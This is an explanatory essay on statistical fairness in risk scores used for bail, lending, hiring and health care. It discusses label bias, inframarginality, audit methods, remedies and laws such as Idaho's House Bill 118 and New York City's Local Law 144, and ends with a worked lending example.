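Leaving out group membership does not always distort the scores. In the hospital data discussed below, race-blind predictions of spending were calibrated for Black and white patients, so race would have added little. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that omitting an informative trait prevents the best possible decisions, but they acknowledge that the loss can be small and that the social benefits of a blind score may outweigh it.

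Including group membership can also compensate for faulty features. US police are more likely to arrest minorities than white people for the same drug offenses. A Black defendant with two drug arrests has therefore probably sold drugs less often than a white defendant with two. A model with race as an input can learn to give less weight to Black defendants' drug arrests. But it learns this from recorded outcomes, so the correction works only if those outcomes are accurate.

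### Arrests instead of crimes

*Label bias* is an error in the recorded outcome itself. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning.

Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 members, half with a 20% risk of committing a crime and half with a 60% risk. Police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in X and half of those in Y. Members of X then have a 15% or 45% risk of arrest, and members of Y have a 10% or 30% risk. A court that detains everyone whose risk of arrest is above 35% will detain 500 members of X and none of Y.

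An auditor with the arrest records would find perfectly calibrated scores and a false positive rate of 39% in X and zero in Y. The two groups commit crimes equally often, but their risks of arrest are distributed differently, so someone who knew about inframarginality might attribute the gap to a difference in risk. In this case, the group with the higher false positive rate is also the one that the court treats more harshly, but the error rates would be the same if police treated everyone alike and X's members offended more.

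In health care, error rates can make the wrong group look disadvantaged. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that chose patients for a program of extra care by predicting their medical spending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reanalyzed a synthetic version of the data, covering about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients, and predicted who would have high costs. Their predictions were calibrated by race, but among patients with similar predictions, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions. This is probably because Black patients had worse access to care, so the same illness led to less spending.

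Black patients were more likely than white patients to have high costs, so the false negative rate, the share of high-cost patients left out of the program, was lower for Black patients. An auditor would conclude that the program favored Black patients. Equalizing the rate would have reduced the number of Black patients in the program's roughly 1,000 places from 205 to 113. Obermeyer and colleagues instead recommended predicting patients' health rather than their costs.

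Only a better measure of the outcome can reveal label bias. Hospitals have one in their records of chronic conditions, but courts have no direct record of crime. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) describes a way to estimate how often crimes lead to arrest in each group, using national surveys of crime victims and drug users. Dividing a group's arrests by that rate gives an estimate of its crimes. For example, if one crime in five leads to an arrest, ten arrests imply about fifty crimes.

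Adding features does not remove label bias and can make its effects worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel simulate a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighborhood. Of two defendants with the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch more offenders. That defendant is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest but, in some versions of the simulation, worsens its predictions of crime.

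*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) restates the condition that a designer should leave out a feature if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with a higher chance of the recorded outcome but a lower chance of the true one, or the reverse. A court can therefore have a good reason to ignore information, unlike the redlining bank.

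### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers prefer to predict arrests for violent crime because police have less discretion over them. The racial mix of people arrested for violent offenses is also similar to the racial mix of offenders that victims report.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was largest for assaults and robbery and small for murder and rape.

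Location explains much of the difference. In Memphis, police made an arrest for 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, they made an arrest for 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

If this pattern held everywhere, records of violent arrests would understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. But it may largely disappear within a single county, and Florida was not among the 16 states. The data also omit unreported crimes, and some police agencies may not have submitted incidents that led to no arrest. Fogliato and colleagues still doubt that arrests are a reliable measure of violent crime, because the chance of arrest varies widely by place and offense. It was about 70% for murder but below 30% for rape, so a score trained on arrests could badly underestimate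 the risk posed by sex offenders.

### A wrong number and an unjust cause

Some critics say that a measured difference in risk is false. Others say that it is true but results from past injustice. In the example, police arrested offenders in X more often than offenders in Y. Suppose instead that police treated the groups alike, and X's members committed more crimes because of bad schools and housing discrimination. The arrest records could be identical in the two cases, but a court should respond differently to each.

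If the measured difference in risk is false, the court's decisions violate the single-threshold rule. A 35% risk of arrest corresponds to a 47% risk of committing a crime in X and a 70% risk in Y, so the court is holding X to a much stricter standard. It should look for a better measure of the outcome or, if it can't find one, correct the scores for the estimated bias.

If the difference is real, lowering X's scores would make them inaccurate. The injustice is then a reason to address its causes, and perhaps to count detention as more harmful to X's members, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that it does not make the risk estimates inaccurate.

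An accurate prediction can mislead when it is used for the wrong purpose. The hospital's spending predictions for Black patients were accurate, and a finance department could have used them. But the hospital used them to decide who was sickest, which they measured poorly. Past injustice can also keep producing bad data, for example when police patrol the places where they made arrests before and so record more crime there.

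### The argument that fairness may cost nothing

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses label bias to challenge the view that equalizing group metrics makes the public less safe. Critics of these metrics measure the reduction in safety by the loss of accuracy in predicting rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests are biased against Black people, so a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime more accurately. They conclude that a fairness constraint does not reduce safety if the correction it makes is no larger than the bias in arrests.

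Groups X and Y show that the logic is sound. If the court also detained the riskier half of Y, it would satisfy demographic parity. Its mistakes among those 500 people would rise from 150 to 350 when measured by arrests, but fall from 300 to 200 when measured by crimes.

Whether demographic parity improves the court's decisions then depends on the size of the bias in arrests, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not measure. The size of the correction depends on the gap in flagging rates, whatever its cause. If X's members really did commit more crimes, demographic parity would change the court's decisions in the same way and could make them worse.

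As indirect evidence, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Black defendants' COMPAS scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of similar defendants, and compare this with an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention from another study. Neither figure measures how often police arrest offenders of each race. They say that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables does not include it, so the difference in scores may partly reflect earlier arrests. Their evidence on drugs is stronger. They cite an estimate that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Fogliato and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite pattern for violent crime, with Black people making up a smaller share of arrests than of offenders.

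Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a standard model amplifies bias. In their data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, and a model trained to reproduce those scores labeled them high-risk 2.66 times as often as others. But a threshold can increase the ratio between groups even when the risks are accurate. In the earlier example, the outcome occurred 1.5 times as often in group A as in group B, and a court using accurate risks and a single 50% threshold flagged members of A twice as often.

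The results of their own parity model are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. The table compares it with their unconstrained model, using records of rearrest. (They define "positive" as high-risk in one place and low-risk in another, but only the second reading gives plausible rearrest rates.)

| | Black, unconstrained | Black, parity | Others, unconstrained | Others, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
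| Rearrested, flagged | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

The parity model flags 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others. It achieves near-equality by flagging almost nobody. This does not correct for racial bias in arrests, because such bias would be no reason to remove 73 of the 82 flags on other defendants.

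Among Black defendants, the model removes 143 flags from people who were rearrested and 61 from people who were not. This reduces the number of mistakes about reoffending only if at least 42 of the 143 (29%) were arrested without having reoffended, even assuming that none of the 61 committed a crime that police missed.

The parity model could do better if the court cares only about violence, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think it should. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants were rearrested for any offense but only 21% for a violent one, so many of the 143 may have posed little danger. The label would then be too broad, a problem that affects defendants of every race. Predicting violent rearrests would address this more directly, although they are rarer and therefore harder to predict.

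Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report equivalent results for equalized odds, but their model does not equalize the error rates. It fails to flag 51% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 72% of the other defendants who were. By their counts, the model loses at most one percentage point of accuracy in either group, but this does not show that equalizing the error rates would reduce accuracy so little.

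Their argument works better for mortgages. In an earlier study, Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on lenders' past approvals, so its accuracy measured agreement with lenders who, by the study's estimate, had treated Black applicants worse. A fairness constraint raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and lowered overall accuracy by about three percentage points. That loss is no reason to reject the constraint, because copying biased decisions has little value. But the data don't include repayments, so they cannot show how many of the newly approved applicants would have repaid.

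## What decision-makers can do in response

A gap in error rates between groups can come from unequal thresholds, faulty records or different risk distributions, and each calls for a different remedy. Decision-makers can take better measurements to find the cause, then change the scores, the thresholds, or what happens to the people they flag.

### Publishing risk distributions and calibration curves

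The easiest response is to publish each group's risk distribution and calibration curve alongside its error rates. A calibration curve shows how often the outcome occurred at each level of estimated risk. An organization that can calculate error rates from a score already has the data for both the distribution and the curve.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do this for diabetes screening. Their risk distributions show 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients above the 1.5% threshold, which explains why one threshold produces different screening rates. (These shares are higher than those reported by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used a smaller sample of the same survey.) The calibration curves show the errors caused by leaving race out of the score, which are a separate problem.

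Neither graph shows when a score ignores useful features, as the redlining bank's score does, and label bias can make a bad score look calibrated. Both graphs also require a score, so where officers or judges decide without one, researchers have to use the threshold test or the robust outcome test instead.

### Comparing people near the threshold

If a tool applies a known cutoff, an auditor can compare outcomes for people whose scores fall in a narrow band around it, so that people far from the cutoff don't affect the comparison. If members of one group in the band have the outcome less often, the cutoff represents a lower risk for that group, so the group faces a stricter standard.

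The drawback is the amount of data it takes. Let p be the outcome rate in the band and d the difference the auditor wants to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that exists), the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n\approx\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

| Outcome rate in the band | Difference to detect | People needed per group |
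|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 50% | 10 points | 390 |
| 25% | 5 points | 1,180 |
| 1.5% | 0.5 points | 9,300 |

All of these people must be inside the band. A band containing 1,570 of the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's table would not be narrow, since it would cover nearly two-thirds of the group. If defendants were spread evenly over the ten COMPAS scores, the scores just above and just below the cut would together include about 740 Black and 490 white defendants. An auditor could then reliably detect only differences of 8 percentage points or more.

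Widening the band brings back the original problem, because the groups can be distributed differently inside it. In the earlier example, a band from 40% to 60% risk contains 400 members of group A, 50% of whom have the outcome, and 350 members of group B, 48.6% of whom do. The court holds both groups to the same threshold, but their outcome rates in the band still differ by 1.4 percentage points. An auditor can instead fit a smooth curve to each group's outcomes and read it at the cutoff. This uses more of the data but assumes the curve has the right shape.

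If a court detains everyone above the cutoff, it has outcomes only for the lower half of the band of scores around the cutoff. The auditor can still compare the groups in that half, but has to assume that scores relate to outcomes in the same way just above the cutoff as just below it.

### Matching people on estimated risk

Another way to get more data is to compare pairs of people with similar risks, at every level of risk. In the earlier example, the court equalized its false positive rates at 17.2% by also flagging 100 of group B's 200 members at 40% risk. Such a comparison would show that, at 40% risk, the court flags half of B and nobody in A.

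Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, include matching in a set of eight fairness metrics. They estimate a "fair-risk score" for each person from features they consider relatively fair, then pair each member of the smaller group with the member of the larger group whose score is closest. For each pair, they divide one person's predicted probability by the other's. The metric is the average of these ratios, and a value of 1 means parity. Other metrics in the set compare whole groups without matching. Users give each metric a weight, and training balances the weighted metrics against accuracy.

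The test used survey data about medical care to predict who would make at least ten medical visits in a year. With no fairness term, the model was about 86.6% accurate. The table shows three versions trained with different weights. The matched metric covers only people who actually made ten or more visits.

| Weight on matched metric | Weight on group metric | Matched ratio | Group ratio | Accuracy |
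|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

The loss of accuracy suggests that the matched people did not have the same risk. If they had, accurate predictions for them would already be the same, and matching them would not reduce accuracy. Rahman and colleagues built each fair-risk score from a single feature, which was a measure of physical health for medical visits and the number of prior offenses for COMPAS. A man and a woman with two prior offenses each would count as equally risky, so a tool that correctly gave the woman a lower score would look unfair.

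The method has other weaknesses. One person can serve as the match for many others, and opposite errors can cancel out, since ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1. The COMPAS results also deserve little weight, because some information about the outcome has probably leaked into the model's inputs. The baseline model was 96.6% accurate, while COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in ProPublica's table.

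Rahman and colleagues use "infra-marginality" to mean the conservative view that differences in risk between groups reflect effort, talent or choice. But the statistical problem arises whatever the cause of those differences, including discrimination.

### Measuring the distance from a single threshold

Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure how far a set of decisions departs from a single-threshold rule. Let C(x) be 1 if the decision-maker flags a person with features x, and 0 otherwise. Let f(x) be 1 if that person's true risk is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Their "degree of infra-marginality" is

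$$\eta=\mathbb{E}\,|C(x)-f(x)|$$

Decision-makers can measure the share of people whose decision differs from the one a single threshold on true risk would give. The share is zero for a court that flags everyone above 50% risk in groups A and B. If the court also flags 100 members of B at 40% risk, the share is 100 out of 2,000 people, or 5%.

Biswas and colleagues prove that η is within δ of the decision-maker's error rate, where δ is the average distance between people's true risks and the decisions a single threshold would give them. At any threshold, δ equals the error rate of the single-threshold rule. The proof relies on the fact that two sets of decisions with very different error rates must also differ from each other.

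They conclude that accurate decisions have a low η, but the bound is often too loose to show this. In the example, δ is 21.25%. The extra 100 flags raise the court's error rate from 21.25% to 22.25%, and by the theorem, η is then between 1% and 43.5%. The error rate rises so little because, on average, 40 of the 100 new flags are correct. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether people at the same risk near the threshold received the same decision.

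The link to accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a court considers a missed crime three times as bad as a needless detention, and so uses a threshold of 25%. The most accurate rule flags only people above 50% risk. By the court's standard, that rule would make the wrong decision for all 400 people at 40% risk, so η would be 20%.

Biswas and colleagues tested the measure on two real datasets. The first, Adult Income, covers about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. A constraint intended to equalize the share of wrong positive predictions between men and women changed nearly half of all decisions and increased that share in both groups. In the second, Medical Expense, which comes from the same survey Rahman and colleagues used, a demographic parity constraint between white and non-white people changed nearly 70% of decisions.

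The 70% figure is due more to the algorithm that imposed the constraint than to parity itself. About 17% of the people had high medical use, so a calibrated model that flags those above 50% risk can flag at most 34% of everyone. Flagging nobody would achieve exact parity and change at most 34% of decisions.

The measure's main weakness is that it depends on true risk, which nobody observes. Biswas and colleagues used a model's own estimates instead, so a model that follows them looks perfect by construction. They also removed education and then race from the income model, and treated the estimates from the full data as the true risk. Low error still coincided with low η, but the full data can omit important features too. In the longer term, they propose making some decisions at random, such as searching a few airport passengers or lending to a small share of applicants, and using the results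 to estimate risk.

### Changing the decision itself

*Better features* are the most direct remedy for a score that treats different people alike. They cost money to collect and may widen a gap before they narrow it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues advise against assuming that training data should always mirror the population. If features predict outcomes the same way for everyone, extra data on any group helps, so the designer can collect whichever data is cheapest. If a group has distinctive patterns, the designer may need to collect more data on it than its size would suggest.

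*Graded decisions* replace one large step with several small ones. Suppose a lender borrows at 5% and recovers nothing from a default. It breaks even by charging 10.5% interest at a 5% risk of default, 16.7% at a 10% risk and 31% at a 20% risk. Applicants with risks of 19% and 21% then get similar offers, whereas a cutoff at 20% would approve one and reject the other. This limits the damage from small errors in the scores, but it doesn't remove the inframarginality problem. In a group with more high-risk members, borrowers who repay will still pay more interest on average. High rates can also push borrowers into default. A court can choose among reminders, supervision and detention, but each step adds another threshold to justify.

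Decision-makers can offer *help* that lowers the risk instead of reacting to it. In a simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a program can divide its $10,000 budget for rides to court in different ways.

| Share of rides for Black residents | Black residents who avoid jail | White residents who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
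| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Moving from 30% to 50% keeps 135 more Black residents and 155 fewer white residents out of jail, a nearly even exchange. Moving from 50% to 70% keeps 75 more Black residents and 165 fewer white residents out of jail. Survey respondents chose 55% on average. Officials can use figures like these to debate the actual tradeoff, whereas a rule requiring equal shares would settle it without discussion. The simulation assumes that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, so a real program would probably achieve less.

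*Lotteries near the threshold* do little harm because releasing and detaining are about equally good there. In the Broward County example, where the threshold was 25%, releasing a defendant with a 30% risk did a net 0.2 units of harm. If a court released half of the defendants between 25% and 30% by lot, and they were spread evenly over that range, the average net harm would be 0.05 units per defendant. The court would learn what happens when it releases such people, which it could not learn by detaining them all. A lottery that only releases people is also easier to defend than one that detains some who would otherwise go free. But a lottery will not equalize error rates, and a defendant who loses can fairly complain that someone with the same record was released.

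### Different thresholds for different groups

A decision-maker who thinks mistakes harm one group more can set a separate threshold for that group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish people who value a fairness constraint for its own sake from people who value it for its results. Someone who values the constraint for its results should be able to state which results justify the separate threshold.

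Decision-makers can test such a policy by working out what its thresholds imply about harms. To screen 85% of every racial group for diabetes, doctors would need thresholds of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Those thresholds would be right only if a needless test, relative to a missed diagnosis, were about two and a half times as bad for an Asian patient as for a white one, and nobody has suggested a reason to believe that. It is more plausible that detention does more harm to Black defendants, or in neighborhoods where many residents are already in jail, and researchers could try to measure this.

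US law leaves little room for setting different thresholds by race, even when the reasons are good. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that courts often apply heightened scrutiny to explicit uses of race, a standard that is very hard to meet. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex.

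A court can avoid some of these limits by considering the harm that detaining each person would cause. It could require a higher risk before detaining anyone with young children or a job, whatever their race. This fits the reasoning better because the harm comes from losing a parent or a wage. This approach won't account for harm that falls on a whole neighborhood.

### What the rules require

Idaho came close to requiring equal error rates. As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned any pretrial risk algorithm until tests showed it to be "free of bias". The bill defined this as predicting successfully at the same rate for protected classes as for everyone else, with a balanced rate of error.

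The wording is ambiguous. If "successfully" refers to precision and "error" to both error rates, Chouldechova's identity implies that no tool can pass the test when base rates differ unless it predicts perfectly. If both terms refer to overall accuracy, they set the same requirement, and a tool could pass while making mostly false positives in one group and mostly false negatives in another.

The bill became law in amended form, without that test. According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents worried that a strict rule on bias would block reforms that relied on the tools to reduce jail populations. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, said he would rather eliminate the tools than use biased ones, but accepted a bill about transparency. The Idaho Legislature records that the bill passed its final House vote 60–0 and that the governor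 signed it on March 28, 2019.

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) opens the data and documents behind each tool to public inspection and testing. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores, and companies can't cite trade secrets to withhold the material in court. This access is arguably more useful than the original test, because an outsider with the data can check calibration and risk distributions as well as error rates. The Idaho Supreme Court's 2024 order *In re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* allows courts to consider only tools the Supreme Court has approved, starting in January 2025. The Supreme Court approved two, on condition that the state validates them locally at least every five years. The order does not specify which group comparisons a validation must include.

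New York City regulates hiring tools through selection rates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires employers to obtain a bias audit within the year before they use an automated tool. The audit must calculate the selection rate for each race, ethnicity and sex category (the share of its applicants who are selected) and the category's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate). The law sets no minimum ratio, although US employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

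A selection rate is an inframarginal statistic, so the audit can mislead in both directions. An employer that interviewed everyone in groups A and B with more than a 50% chance of doing the job well would have an impact ratio of 0.5. If it lowered its threshold for group B alone and also interviewed B's 200 members with a 40% chance, the ratio would be 1. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race.

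Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak, but that may be changing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. By November 2026 the department that enforces the law had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for data-heavy investigations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

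Federal policy seems to be moving the other way. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a memo can't change the statute, though it can change what federal agencies enforce. None of these state, city or federal measures requires anyone to compare outcomes at the threshold.

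### Reading an error-rate gap

An invented lending example shows how to use the checks together. A bank gains $100 from each repaid loan and loses $400 from each default, so it refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. It has 10,000 applicants from each of two groups, P and Q. The table shows how many would repay if the bank's estimates are right.

| Estimated risk | P: applicants | P: would repay | Q: applicants | Q: would repay |
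|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| 15% | 2,500 | 2,125 | 3,000 | 2,550 |
| 25% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 45% | 3,500 | 1,925 | 1,000 | 550 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,450 | 10,000 | 8,600 |

The false positive rate is the share refused among people who would have repaid. It is 46% for P (3,425 of 7,450) and 15% for Q (1,300 of 8,600).

1. *Find out which outcomes are missing.* The bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so both rates depend on its own estimates. It therefore approves a random half of all applicants at the 25% level and one in twenty at the 45% level, regardless of group.
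2. *Check that the outcome means the same thing in both groups.* If the bank declared P's borrowers in default after one missed payment and Q's after three, label bias would undermine every later step. Suppose the files show the same practice for both.
3. *Compare outcomes on each side of the threshold.* At the 15% level, both groups default 15% of the time. At the 25% level, 160 of 1,000 borrowers from P default (16%), compared with 125 of 500 from Q (25%). The bank has been refusing members of P whose risk was below its own threshold. At the 45% level, 79 of 175 from P and 22 of 50 from Q default. These samples are small, but no plausible error would bring either rate below 20%.
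4. *Look for information the score ignores.* Rent records explain the difference. At the 25% level, applicants who have always paid their rent on time default 10% of the time and the others 30%, whichever group they belong to. Reliable renters make up 70% of P's applicants at that level and 25% of Q's.
5. *Recalculate the gap with the better score and one threshold.* The bank now also approves 1,400 applicants from P and 250 from Q. With the corrected outcomes, P's false positive rate falls from 47% to 31%, and Q's from 15% to 12.5%. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 18.
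6. *Decide what to do about the rest.* The remaining 18 points come from the risk distributions. They represent 2,345 refused members of P who would have repaid, compared with 1,075 in Q.

The random approvals cost the bank about $20,000. The 1,650 additional loans to reliable renters bring in about $82,500 for each set of applicants like this one, so the bank recovers the cost quickly. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would still see a problem, because the bank approves 59% of P and 82.5% of Q, a ratio of 0.72.

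To remove the last 18 points by lowering the approval threshold for P, the bank would have to make about 2,370 more loans to its riskiest applicants. About 1,390 of those borrowers would repay and about 975 would default, and the bank would lose roughly $250,000. If P and Q are racial groups, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would also be a legal obstacle. Smaller loans or payment dates that match paydays might reduce defaults, and the bank could offer them to applicants from both groups.
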